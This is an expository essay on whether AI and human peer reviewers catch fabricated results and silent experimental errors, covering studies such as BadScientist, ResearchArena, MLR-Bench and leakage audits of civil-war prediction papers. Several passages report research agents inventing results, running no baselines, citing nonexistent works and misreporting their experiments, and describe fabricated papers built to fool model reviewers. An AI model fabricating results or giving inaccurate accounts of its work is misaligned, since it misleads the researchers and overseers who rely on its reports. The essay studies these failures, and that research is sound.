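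| Polished presentation | 44.0 | 59.0 | 30.6 |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4 | 53.5 | 34.1 |
| All five | 52.0 | 69.0 | 51.7 |

The *BadScientist* project page advertises acceptance rates of up to 82.0%, but that figure comes from one condition at the looser threshold. At the threshold matched to ICLR's acceptance rate, 67.0% of the same papers were accepted, which is the fairer number to quote.

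The version of *BadScientist* published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gives a different number. Its abstract (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum rate at 18% without naming a condition, whereas the lowest rate among the six conditions in the 2025 version is 32.0%. The new figure may be a slip, since 18 is 100 minus 82, or the experiment may have changed. All the other *BadScientist* figures here come from the 2025 version.

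At the threshold of 7, about 32% of real submissions would be accepted, so the invented papers did at least as well as real ones in every condition. The invented papers that claimed very large improvements did about twice as well. This fits the explanation that reviewers trust the reported numbers and give higher scores to papers that claim larger improvements.

The evidence about polish is weaker. Papers that emphasised presentation were accepted 44.0% of the time, which is above the rate for real submissions but well below the rate for papers that claimed large improvements. GPT-5 wrote all the papers, so they were presumably all fluent, and the study had no roughly written versions to compare them with, so we can't tell how much fluency contributed. The effects also don't simply add up, since papers that combined all five emphases did worse than those that emphasised only large improvements.

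### Reviewers that object and still accept

Jiang, Feng and colleagues used GPT-5 to identify reviews that raised a concern about integrity. By this count, o3's reviews did so for 26% to 51% of papers, depending on the condition. Reviews by the other two models seldom did, for at most 8.2% of papers with o4-mini and 8.0% with GPT-4.1.

The models often raised concerns about a paper and still scored it high enough for acceptance. o3 did this for between 26% and 52% of the papers it raised concerns about. For o4-mini the share was between 50% and 100%, but with about 100 papers per condition, each of those percentages is based on only a handful of papers. The o3 results are solid enough to show that a review can raise a valid objection and still score the paper too high, so anyone who uses only the score will miss the objection.

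Fluent papers and clean plots may raise the score because a typical review form covers several qualities. A paper can be clear, original and, if true, important, and a reviewer that adds up these qualities can treat doubt about the data as one weakness among several. Such a reviewer might take a point off the leaf paper because the 90% could be invented, even though the paper's other qualities wouldn't matter if it were.

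Jiang, Feng and colleagues then tried two remedies on 50 of their invented papers and 50 real ICLR submissions. The first kept the ordinary review but also required the reviewer to label the paper as AI-fabricated or not and quote its evidence. The second dropped the review and asked only for the label. The table gives the percentage of invented papers that each model flagged, followed by the percentage of real papers that it wrongly flagged.

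| Reviewer | Review with check | Check only |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 81.6 / 44.9 | 98.0 / 84.0 |
| o4-mini | 0.0 / 8.0 | 64.0 / 74.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 24.0 / 12.0 |

Only o3's review with a check clearly improved on guessing. It classified 67% of the papers correctly but flagged nearly half of the real ones. When o4-mini did only the check, it flagged real papers more often than invented ones. The instructions also asked the models to detect AI-generated content, which is a different question from whether an experiment took place. A model could answer from the prose style alone, and some authors may well have used AI to write up real results.

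Adding the check to the review raised the share of papers with at least one integrity concern from 57.3% to 86.0%. It also raised acceptances at the threshold of 7 from 28% to 44%. I would not read much into the size of that rise. Based on the main experiment, about 40% of an even mix of real and invented papers should have been accepted without the check, so the 28% may have been low by chance. The result also combines real and invented papers, so some of the additional acceptances may have been deserved. Even so, asking for more suspicion did not make these reviewers stricter.

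*BadScientist* won a best paper award at Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where the coding agent Claude Code audited the submitted code. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) notes that the submission lacked the raw results and the scripts for calculating the acceptance rates, and pointed to an outside website for the results. A reader of the paper alone could not have known this. The audit also rates the work as high-risk, partly on the mistaken grounds that GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 did not exist. A single request to OpenAI's service would have shown that they did, but the auditor could not run anything.

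### Opening the workspace

*BadScientist* used deliberately fabricated papers, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, looked at papers from agents that were supposed to do honest research. In their set-up, ResearchArena, three coding agents received short guidelines, then chose an idea, ran experiments and wrote a paper. Claude Code ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code on Moonshot AI's K2.5. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 areas of computer science, which produced 117 papers.

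The manuscript-only reviewer was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic system that scores papers on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues first tried it on 100 accepted and 100 rejected ICLR 2025 papers. It gave the accepted papers an average of 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, a difference of 0.25 points. Human reviewers gave them averages of 6.54 and 5.02, a difference of 1.52 points.

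The model's scores had standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.75 within the two groups. If they followed a bell curve, the model would rate a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human gap isn't an independent benchmark, because ICLR's decisions relied on those same human scores, which almost guaranteed a wide gap. A second group of people who had no part in the decisions would also have separated the papers less clearly. Still, the model's gap of 0.25 shows that its score carries little information about the decision.

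The agents' papers scored respectably on this scale. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for a typical ICLR submission. The researchers then had all three coding agents review each paper. Unlike the first reviewers, the agents had read-only access to the code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers checked every paper against its artifacts by hand.

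| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 4,023 | 3,421 | 2,461 |
| Average number of figures | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Manuscript-only score | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Artifact-reading score | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Change in score | −0.85 | −0.42 | −0.86 |
| Papers that don't match their artifacts (%) | 31 | 5 | 77 |
| Papers with fake references (%) | 36 | 8 | 72 |

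A paper has a mismatch if its numbers differ from the recorded results, or if the settings or components it describes differ from the code. With 39 papers per agent, the percentages correspond to 12 papers by Claude Code, 2 by Codex and 30 by Kimi Code. Some mismatches may be careless mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues also found results that Kimi Code had invented and baselines it had never run. The count of fake references also includes real works cited with wrong details.

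When reviewers had access to the artifacts, Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. That makes sense, since about a third of Claude Code's papers didn't match their artifacts and almost all of Codex's did. But access may not explain the whole drop in scores, because the reviewers and guidelines also changed, and the new reviewers looked up references online. To isolate the effect of access, the same reviewers would have had to score the papers once with the artifacts and once without them. The drops also don't follow the mismatch rates closely. Claude Code and Kimi Code lost almost the same amount, although 31% of Claude Code's papers and 77% of Kimi Code's didn't match their artifacts.

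The manuscript-only scores rise with paper length and figure count but don't follow the mismatch rates. This pattern is weak because there are only three agents, and better ideas may also explain Claude Code's scores. Comparing papers by the same agent is more informative. Eight of the research areas needed a GPU for their experiments, and five did not. The manuscript-only reviewer scored Codex's papers in the GPU areas 0.61 points higher than Codex's other papers, and Kimi Code's 0.20 higher, while Claude Code's scores were about equal. The artifact-reading reviewers scored each agent's non-GPU work higher, although the difference for Codex was only 0.03.

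Zhang and colleagues say this is because the graphics-processor areas, such as computer vision, are well established, so agents can write polished papers with familiar baselines and plenty of figures. The experiments in these areas are also harder to complete, so the papers look better even though the work behind them is worse. This explanation is plausible, and it is the study's best evidence that presentation and substance can affect the score in opposite directions. But it remains an interpretation, because nobody measured polish separately and the topics also differed.

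As in *BadScientist*, a review's text could be more critical than its score. The Stanford reviewer gives no decision, so Zhang and colleagues read its reviews and judged whether each amounted to an acceptance. By that standard, the reviewer accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, 52% of those ICLR had rejected, and 41% of Claude Code's. Yet Claude Code's papers had a higher average score than the rejected ICLR papers.

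### The same experiments with different writers

One way to measure how much the writing matters is to keep the experiments fixed and change only the writer. Part of *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for research agents, comes close to this. It contains 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops and splits the work into stages. In the experiment stage, Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, worked on ten of the tasks. In the writing stage, three models received the reports, figures and logs from those ten tasks, and each model wrote a paper on every task.

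Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the papers. The table shows the averages of their scores for clarity, for soundness (whether the methods and evidence support the conclusions) and overall.

| Writer | Clarity | Soundness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.05 | 6.05 | 6.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.80 | 5.85 | 6.50 |
| o4-mini | 7.25 | 5.05 | 5.90 |

The order is the same in every column. Papers based on the same experiments differed by a full point in soundness depending on which model wrote them. After looking through the papers, Chen and colleagues suggest that Gemini scored higher because it gave detailed formal explanations, with algorithms, formulas and derivations, while o4-mini was terse and therefore less clear. If so, formal detail seems to have improved the judges' opinion of the evidence as well as of the explanation.

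This is the cleanest comparison I know of in these studies, but it is far from conclusive. Ten papers per writer is a small sample, and soundness scores varied by about a point from paper to paper. The two judges came from the same model families as the two highest-scoring writers, so they may have scored prose like their own higher. A writer can also legitimately affect a paper's soundness, for instance by drawing a more cautious conclusion from a poor experiment.

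Chen and colleagues report that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases, which probably means eight of the ten tasks in the experiment stage. Usually the code failed to run and the agent made up results. In that stage the judges could read the execution log, the kind of record that shows a failed run. Neither judge gave the experiments an average overall score above 7, but Claude, which was judging work by an agent that ran on the same model, gave much higher scores than Gemini.

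Chen and colleagues tested their judge against ten experts who had reviewed for top conferences. They found that a model and an expert agreed about as well as two experts did. Like the Automated Reviewer's match with conference decisions, this agreement doesn't show that either the model or the experts would find an invented number.

### Model reviewers that never accepted a paper

The studies so far suggest that model reviewers are too easily pleased, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing for experiments. The people who wrote the submissions then reviewed the results and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

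The agents had instructions to get model reviews from a second agent and outside services such as refine.ink as they worked. Their self-review never returned an acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision, and the model reviews raised many of the points that human experts made later. The agents were more at fault than the reviewers, because they mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings and continued in the same unpromising directions.

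This is good evidence that a model will not approve of everything that looks like a paper. Part of the difference from *BadScientist* may be progress, since these reviews came from 2026, whereas o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 were models from 2025. But the papers differed even more than the models did. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had synthesised or picked by hand, and had presented weak negative results as real findings. They said so in the papers. The experts also complained of dense prose and gave the two papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. The test therefore does not show how the same reviewers would have treated a fluent paper with a hidden fault.

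The test also included no good papers, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. We therefore can't tell whether these reviewers recognised bad work or were just harsh. The study covered two research questions, and its experts knew that an AI had written the papers, so it is better evidence about the content of the criticism than about how often model reviewers are right. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome, so the agents' poor work is less likely to be peculiar to one model.

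### Faults that a reader can see

The table lists faults from these studies by what a reader would need in order to find them.

| Fault | What the reader needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The text contradicts a plot | The paper | The claim about two models in the AI Scientist-v2's accepted paper |
| The evidence is too thin for the claim | The paper, if it describes the experiments honestly | The small datasets in Kirgis and colleagues' two projects |
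| A cited work doesn't exist | The paper and a literature search | Many of Kimi Code's references |
| A reported number differs from the recorded one | The paper and the result files | Mismatches in ResearchArena |
| The authors never ran a baseline | The code and logs | Some of Kimi Code's comparisons |
| Training and test data overlap | The data, or the code that makes it | The 57% overlap in the AI Scientist-v2's paper |

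The condition in the second row gives authors an incentive to fabricate, because an author who tested one small dataset reveals the weakness by describing the experiment honestly and could hide it by inventing three more. In ResearchArena, 41% of Codex's papers had underpowered experiments, meaning too few datasets, models or repeated runs to support a conclusion. Codex described many of them as pilot studies. Its papers also had by far the fewest mismatches, yet their manuscript-only scores were lower than Claude Code's. Those lower scores may be right for small studies, but a reviewer without artifacts can't give Codex credit for reporting its results accurately.

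Candour can also inflate the score. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the model reviewers, with or without artifacts, treated honesty about negative results as a strength where human reviewers would not have. An author can admit a weakness without improving the experiment, much as Kirgis and colleagues' agents added caveats.

Automatic reviewers may miss a fault even when it is visible on the page. Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether they notice when a paper's results, interpretations and claims don't fit together. This check needs no code or data, so a manuscript-only reviewer should be best at it. The test was counterfactual, to isolate the effect of flawed reasoning on the review, and the flaws had no significant effect across a range of review systems. The critical reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' projects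 show that models can find faulty reasoning in some papers, but not that the reviews would have been more favorable if the reasoning had been sound.

Fake references are easier to deal with because they can be checked with a search, but they still get through peer review. In 2026, ACL reversed its acceptance of papers because they cited works that did not exist.

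## Which experimental errors leave no sign in the paper?

Many false results appear in papers whose authors ran the experiment and copied its numbers correctly, but a mistake in the data, code or settings had already made those numbers misleading. Searching for fake references and checking the result files for invented numbers would not expose these mistakes.

### False conclusions from correctly copied numbers

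Suppose 570 of the leaf paper's 1,000 test photographs are copies of training photographs. The program has memorized the copies and labels all of them correctly, but it gets only 60% of the 430 new photographs right. With these illustrative figures, the authors would measure an accuracy of

0.57 × 100% + 0.43 × 60% = 82.8%

The log would also contain 82.8%, but a farmer with a new leaf could expect only 60%. The overlap adds 0.57 × (100 − 60) = 22.8 points here, but it would add nothing if the program did equally well on copied and new photographs. A grader therefore can't calculate how much to subtract from the score using the 57% overlap alone, and somebody has to score the two groups separately.

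A comparison can also be wrong without any sign in the paper. In another invented example, a paper reports a score of 84 for a new method and 80 for the baseline, but the baseline was run with a wrong flag (an option set when starting a program). With the right flag, it would have scored 85. The paper therefore reports a gain of four points when the new method is actually one point worse. Both 84 and 80 appear in the logs, so checking the reported scores against them would not reveal that the conclusion is false.

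When a result is fabricated, the paper doesn't match the logs. The authors report 84 when the logged value is 71, or there is no log because nobody ran the experiment. Some of Kimi Code's papers in ResearchArena had fabricated results, and people caught them by comparing the papers with the artifacts. That comparison can't catch a wrong result that was reported accurately, because the paper matches the logs. To catch that kind of error, a grader has to ask whether the experiment measured what the authors say it measured.

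The distinction does not depend on whether the researcher is honest. A researcher can deliberately weaken a baseline and report its score accurately, and an honest researcher can copy a number from the wrong log.

Rerunning the code doesn't rule out errors either. On Princeton University's project page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that getting the same numbers from the same code and data is too narrow a definition of reproducibility. Under that definition, a result caused by a bug counts as reproducible.

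### Six silent errors in code

Each snippet below would run to the end and produce a believable score. The first three errors are in the data, and the others are in the choice of model, the comparison and the measurement.

**Duplicates** can arise when a script enlarges a dataset before splitting it:

```python
photos = photos + [mirror(p) for p in photos]
train, test = random_split(photos)
```

If a script mirrors photographs before splitting them into training and test sets, a photograph can land in the training set and its mirror image in the test set. The script should split first and then mirror only the training photographs. Someone reading the code can spot this error, but they can't spot duplicates that were already in the files because two people had uploaded the same picture.

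**Preprocessing** leaks when it learns from all the data. Suppose the leaf dataset also has a humidity reading for each plant, with some readings missing, and the script fills the gaps with estimates:

```python
filled = imputer.fit_transform(all_rows)
train, test = filled[:8000], filled[8000:]
```

The first line finds patterns in every row, including the test rows, and uses them to fill the gaps. If the rows contain the label "healthy" or "diseased", the estimated humidity of a test plant partly reveals its label. The imputer should learn its patterns from the training rows alone and never use the test labels.

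**Undisclosed synthetic data** can come from a convenience that somebody forgot to remove:

```python
try:
    photos = load("leaves/")
except FileNotFoundError:
    photos = synthetic_leaves(10000)
```

This lets a programmer test the rest of the script before the data arrive. If the folder's name is later mistyped, the final experiment also runs on computer-made leaves, while the paper names the real dataset. Undisclosed subsampling can happen just as easily. If a line such as `test = test[:100]` is left in after debugging, the 90% comes from 100 photographs instead of 1,000, and its margin of error is about three times as wide. In both cases the score matches the log, but the paper describes the data incorrectly.

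**Model choice by test score** can come down to one word:

```python
best = max(versions, key=lambda v: accuracy(v, test))
```

The last word should be `val`, for the validation set. Suppose each of 20 versions is really 90% accurate. On 1,000 photographs, luck moves a score by about 0.95 points (one standard deviation), so the best of 20 independent scores would average about 91.8%. The real inflation is smaller because versions of one program tend to fail on the same photographs.

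**A badly run baseline** may be visible only in a configuration file:

```yaml
new_method: {steps: 50000, augment: true}
baseline:   {steps: 5000,  augment: false}
```

A paper may train its baseline for a tenth as many steps as its own method, and without the mirrored photographs that its own method gets. This could be a mistake, or it could be how the baseline's inventors trained it. To tell which, a reader has to know how the baseline should be trained, and that information is often in someone else's paper or code.

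**A faulty metric** can have the right name and the wrong formula:

```python
accuracy = correct / answered
```

If the program declines to label 100 difficult photographs and gets 810 of the other 900 right, this line gives 90%, but accuracy on the whole test set is 81%.

The table shows what a grader would find at each level of access. "A run" means repeating the authors' evaluation and then doing the extra check that would reveal the error.

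| Error | The paper | The code and settings | The logs | A run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | An ordinary split | Mirroring before the split, but not copies already in the files | Normal set sizes and the reported score | The same score; a search for copies finds them |
| Preprocessing on all the data | At most a sentence about filling gaps | The faulty call, unless it was in an earlier script | Usually nothing | The same score; refitting on the training set changes it |
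| Model choice by test score | One final score | `test` in place of `val` | Perhaps a test score for every version | The same score; fresh data usually gives a lower one |
| Badly run baseline | A believable baseline score | The setting, to a reader who knows the right one | The setting or the number of steps, if recorded | The same 80; the right flag gives 85 |
| Faulty metric | The word "accuracy" | The formula | The reported score, perhaps with the counts | The same 90%; a recount gives 81% |
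| Undisclosed sample or synthetic data | The real dataset's name and size | The leftover line | The number of photographs or a warning, if recorded | The same score if the cause is still there; a count or a look at the data reveals it |

Which errors show in a paper depends on how much the authors choose to write. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors fill in a "model info sheet", which requires them to argue point by point that their results are free of leakage. Princeton University describes the sheets as a way to make errors more apparent. However, nobody can verify a sheet's claims without working code and data, and the sheets cover only leakage.

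### Silent errors in research on civil war

Several of these errors have occurred in real political science papers. In *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2021) examined recent papers that used machine learning to predict civil wars. They found 124 papers in a search, of which 15 predicted civil war and tested the predictions on separate data. Twelve of the 15 came with complete code and data, and they read the code of all 12.

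They found leakage in four papers, the only ones that claimed newer machine-learning methods beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had appeared in leading journals, and readers could not have inferred any of the errors from the text. Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.015 in ROC-AUC in the fourth.

The four papers also reported their results faithfully. Kapoor and Narayanan ran the original code on the original data and reproduced three papers' figures almost exactly. The fourth paper's figures differed more, but the methods still ranked in the same order.

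That fourth paper, by Muchlinski and colleagues, had the preprocessing error. More than 95% of the values in its test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. The authors didn't report this. They filled the gaps using the training and test data together, including the record of which test cases were wars, so the test set consisted mostly of estimates that already reflected the answers. Two published critiques missed this error, and the authors' revised code still contained it.

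The error then spread to papers by Wang, who had written one of the critiques, and by Colaresi and Mahmood. Both papers took the filled-in training data from Muchlinski and colleagues and split it into new training and test sets. The gaps had been filled before the split, so the new test rows had the same problem. A grader that read only the new code could have missed the leak, because it was already in the file that the code loaded. The later papers also seemed to confirm the original finding independently, even though they reused its flawed data.

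A paper by Kaufman and colleagues had a simpler leak. Their model predicted civil war using every other variable in a dataset, including some that recorded civil wars as other datasets had counted them, so it could more or less look up the answer. They also used a wrong method to choose the settings for one of their baselines, which made it predict peace every time. Wars are rare, so a model like that still has high accuracy and its score needn't look odd. Without the leak, none of the models beat the simple rule that this year will be like last year.

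A paper by Blair and Sambanis had a metric problem too. They said they had smoothed the curve used to calculate AUC to make it easier to read, but didn't mention that they had also calculated the AUC from the smoothed curve. When the AUC was calculated in the usual way, the difference they had highlighted disappeared. A careful reader could have doubted the result for another reason, because the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan give a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for the best model's AUC of 0.85.

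The leaks were probably in the papers with the striking claims for a reason. Researchers usually look for a bug when a new method scores surprisingly badly, but they have less reason to when it scores surprisingly well. If so, silent errors will be more common among impressive results, and a reviewer that rewards large improvements will favor papers that contain them. But twelve papers are too few to show this. Kapoor and Narayanan also ran almost none of the code in which they saw nothing wrong, so the other eight papers may contain errors they missed.

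### How much leakage people have found

Kapoor and Narayanan divide leakage into eight types in three groups. One group covers failures to separate the training and test sets: having no test set, preprocessing the two sets together, using test data to select the model's input variables, and leaving duplicates in the data. Another covers the use of variables the model shouldn't have, such as records of civil wars in other datasets.

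In the remaining group, the test data don't represent the cases that the claim is about. A model may train on data from after the events it has to predict. The training and test sets may not be independent, for example because both contain photographs of the same diseased plant. Or the test sample may be biased, for example because someone left out the blurry photographs. A search for identical files would find none of these problems.

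The count of affected papers has grown overall as more people have looked. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) counted 329 papers in 17 fields. The peer-reviewed version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), lowered the number to 294. Their latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields, gathered from 41 studies of errors in published work.

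These numbers can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the researchers behind the 41 studies looked where they expected trouble. The results also vary widely. One study of neuroimaging found leakage in 18 of 122 papers, while one of legal research found it in 156 of 171, and those 156 papers make up almost a quarter of the whole count. The list leaves out research on new machine-learning methods, so it is weak evidence about submissions to a conference like NeurIPS. It also covers only leakage and not other errors, such as badly run baselines.

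The most common error in the list is the lack of any training-test split, found in 14 of the 41 studies, and a paper's own description of its evaluation may reveal it. Ten studies found training and test data preprocessed together, nine found that researchers had used test data to select variables, and four found duplicates. Those errors are harder to see from the paper alone. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, an article in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI Snake Oil, mentions a cancer study published in *Nature* in 2020 that had more than 600 citations by the time someone found the leak.

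### The overlap in the AI Scientist-v2's paper

The AI Scientist-v2's accepted workshop paper has a leak, and its code is public. The agent trained a small neural network to do arithmetic such as 3+4 and 7*2. It added a training penalty meant to help the network handle new combinations of numbers and operators, and reported that the penalty didn't help. According to the paper, the network learned from 1,000 random expressions, and the test set was "200 expressions not seen during training". Without the penalty, the network scored about 84% on the test set.

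Yamada and colleagues picked three of the agent's roughly 40 ideas, ran each several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each without editing it. The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, invites negative results and received 43 submissions that year. Its reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones.

The manuscript with scores of 6, 7 and 6 ranked in roughly the top 45% of submissions to a workshop that accepted 70%. Yamada and colleagues withdrew it after the reviews, as agreed with the organisers beforehand, so it never reached the final stage, in which the organisers could have overruled the reviewers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the account of the project in *Nature*, reports that the organisers would very probably have accepted it.

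Two of the three reviewers let Yamada and colleagues publish their reviews. One gave the paper a 7 with a confidence of 4 out of 5, and praised its baseline and comparisons. The other gave it a 6 with a confidence of 2. Neither mentioned any overlap between the training and test sets, which is understandable because the paper stated that there was none.

The agent's code generated each expression like this:

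```python
numbers = list(range(1, 10))
num1, num2 = np.random.choice(numbers, 2)
op = np.random.choice(operator_set)
```

The same expression can appear in both sets. Two numbers from 1 to 9 make only 81 combinations for each operator, so addition and multiplication give 162 possible expressions. Yamada and colleagues generated the data ten times with those two operators, and the overlap of about 57% is the average.

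The real overlap between the test and training sets may have been close to total. The training set was 1,000 random draws from 162 expressions, so the chance that it missed a particular one is (1 − 1/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The reported 57% would make sense if repeated test expressions were counted only once, because 200 draws from 162 expressions give about 115 different ones, and 115 is 57.5% of 200. This is a reconstruction, since Yamada and colleagues don't explain how they counted, but the arithmetic fits closely.

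A very careful reviewer could have become suspicious. Even with all four basic operators, there are only 324 expressions of the kind the paper gives as examples. After 1,000 random draws, about 15 would remain unseen, far too few for a test set of 200 different unseen expressions. But the paper also says that the test set included "increased operator complexity", which a reader could take to mean longer expressions, and there are enough of those to make the numbers possible. Only the code shows that all the expressions were short.

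Leakage usually makes a method look better than it is, whereas this paper reported a failure. The overlap still undermines the paper's conclusion about whether the penalty helps with new combinations, because the test set was full of old ones. If the penalty made the network slightly worse at memorizing and better at generalizing, this experiment would have shown only the harm. The code also applied the penalty to the embeddings, which represent the input symbols, whereas the paper's formula applies it to the hidden states that the network computes from them.

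Yamada and colleagues reran one of the agent's experiments because a network with an added component called attention had scored 100%. It scored 100% again on the numbers 1 to 9, but only 56% on the numbers 10 to 19. The network without attention fell from 85% to 0%. They concluded that the original task had been too easy, which may be right, but the new test doesn't measure the effect of the overlap between training and test data. Ten numbers and two operators make only 200 expressions, so if the sets were the same size as before, nearly all of the new test expressions would also have been in the training data.

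Yamada and colleagues call the overlap a potential issue that could significantly affect the reliability of the results. They still judged the paper technically sound and scored it 5 out of 10 as a workshop paper, a borderline accept, and 4 out of 10 as a conference paper. That seems generous for an experiment that couldn't test its hypothesis, though a workshop on negative results has a lower bar than a conference.

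They had also looked at the code when choosing what to submit. One criterion in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* was whether the code implemented the idea correctly and ran without errors, but code can run without errors and still draw its test set from the training data. Sakana AI's announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), describes a code review meant to ensure that the results were reproducible. It doesn't mention the overlap between the training and test sets, which would not stop the results from being reproduced.

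The announcement gives the three human scores but none from the company's own Automated Reviewer. The closest published evidence is in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, which reports that the Automated Reviewer's average rating for papers the agent wrote with recent models approached borderline for a workshop. The Automated Reviewer would have had the same disadvantage as the human reviewers on this paper, because it works from the text of the PDF, including the sentence about expressions not seen during training.

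## How often do model reviewers catch these errors?

The overlap in the AI Scientist-v2's paper was visible only in the code, but a grader who has the code may still miss such an error. In the most direct test, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had one model look for faults in research projects, first from the paper alone and then with the code and logs as well.

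### Four pitfalls, with and without the code

The projects came from two research agents, the AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. Both worked on an invented puzzle about strings of coloured shapes, which no model could have seen in training. Luo and colleagues chose four pitfalls: testing only on easy datasets (inappropriate benchmark selection), data leakage, reporting only flattering measures (metric misuse), and trying several versions and reporting only the one with the best test score (post-hoc selection bias).

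For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model from 2025, had to answer yes or no. In the manuscript-only condition, it received the paper, the task description and a short list of things to check. In the artifact-reading condition, it also received the code and logs. The table gives accuracy, true-positive rate and false-positive rate, in percent.

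| Pitfall | Paper alone: accuracy | True-positive / false-positive rate | With code and logs: accuracy | True-positive / false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5 | 67 / 52 | 72.5 | 87 / 42 |
| Data leakage | 45.5 | 47 / 56 | 80.0 | 83 / 22 |
| Metric misuse | 49.0 | 42 / 44 | 73.5 | 76 / 29 |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5 | 32 / 25 | 70.0 | 67 / 27 |
| Overall | 51.4 | 47 / 44 | 74.0 | 78 / 30 |

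From the paper alone, the grader was guessing. It flagged 47% of the leaky projects and 56% of the clean ones, and a coin could easily have produced the same 91 right answers out of 200. With the code and logs, it caught 83% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 22% of the clean projects. (Those two rates imply an accuracy of 80.5% rather than the printed 80.0%, a difference of one project.)

Luo and colleagues report that Fisher's exact test gave p-values below one in ten million for all four pitfalls. When the test is run on the accuracies in the table, only leakage has a p-value that small. For benchmark selection, the number of correct answers rose from 115 to 145, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. The improvements are still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for some of them is much weaker than for leakage.

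### Missing information or poor reading?

The 45.5% can't show that the model reads papers badly, because the papers may have contained no sign of the leaks. The agents had not leaked test data on their own, so Luo and colleagues planted the leaks. They edited the code so that the training set included the test set, then edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If they left the papers unchanged, a human expert reading them would also have been guessing.

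The other pitfalls fit this explanation. With only the manuscript, the grader was least accurate on the two pitfalls that Luo and colleagues say they planted, one of which is metric misuse. It was most accurate on benchmark selection, where it could compare the datasets in the paper with the list of available ones in the task description. These differences are small and may be partly due to chance.

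A real leak can produce a score that is too good for the method, which gives a reviewer a clue. Planting a leak this way may also remove that clue, because if nobody updated the paper, it still reported the score obtained without the leak. The experiment is therefore good evidence that papers can lack the information needed to find a leak, as Luo and colleagues argue, but we can learn little from it about how well a model uses the clues that some papers do contain.

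The 83%, by contrast, comes from conditions that made detection easier than it would be in ordinary review. The grader's prompt named the pitfall and specified what to check, such as whether the program had used test data in training or tuning, while a conference reviewer gets a paper and a general form. The planted leak was also crude and visible in the logs, but real leaks often leave logs that look normal.

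Small changes to a grader's instructions can greatly affect how many errors it catches. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) studied an auditor that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and checked code written by another company's model. The auditor flagged 10 of 56 short programs with hidden faults. Adding one sentence that told it to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised that number to 25. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose, by 12.5 percentage points, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change.

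A stronger model might do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash under the same conditions, and a corrected prompt might also help. In the appendix, the prompt for post-hoc selection ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage. This may be a copying error in the appendix, but if the grader received that question, it could help explain why accuracy with code and logs was lowest for post-hoc selection.

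### What the rates mean when most projects are sound

Half of the projects in the experiment had a leak. In a real pile of submissions the share is probably lower, which changes what a flag means. If *b* is the share of projects that leak, the share of flags that are correct (the precision) is

precision = *b* × TPR / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects leak, so *b* is 0.1, and the grader has the rates from the table.

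| What the grader reads | Leaks flagged | Leaks missed | Sound projects flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 47 | 53 | 504 | 8.5% |
| Paper, code and logs | 83 | 17 | 198 | 30% |

Flags based on the paper alone would be right 8.5% of the time, compared with 10% for projects picked at random. The difference is probably noise, but there is no sign that the flags help.

With the code and logs, seven out of ten flags would still be false alarms, so a conference that rejected every flagged paper would reject 198 sound papers to stop 83 leaky ones. The flags could still save a lot of work if people used them to choose which projects to check first. A human who checked only the 281 flagged projects would have a chance to find 83 of the 100 leaks, and only 17 of the 719 unflagged projects (2.4%) would contain a leak.

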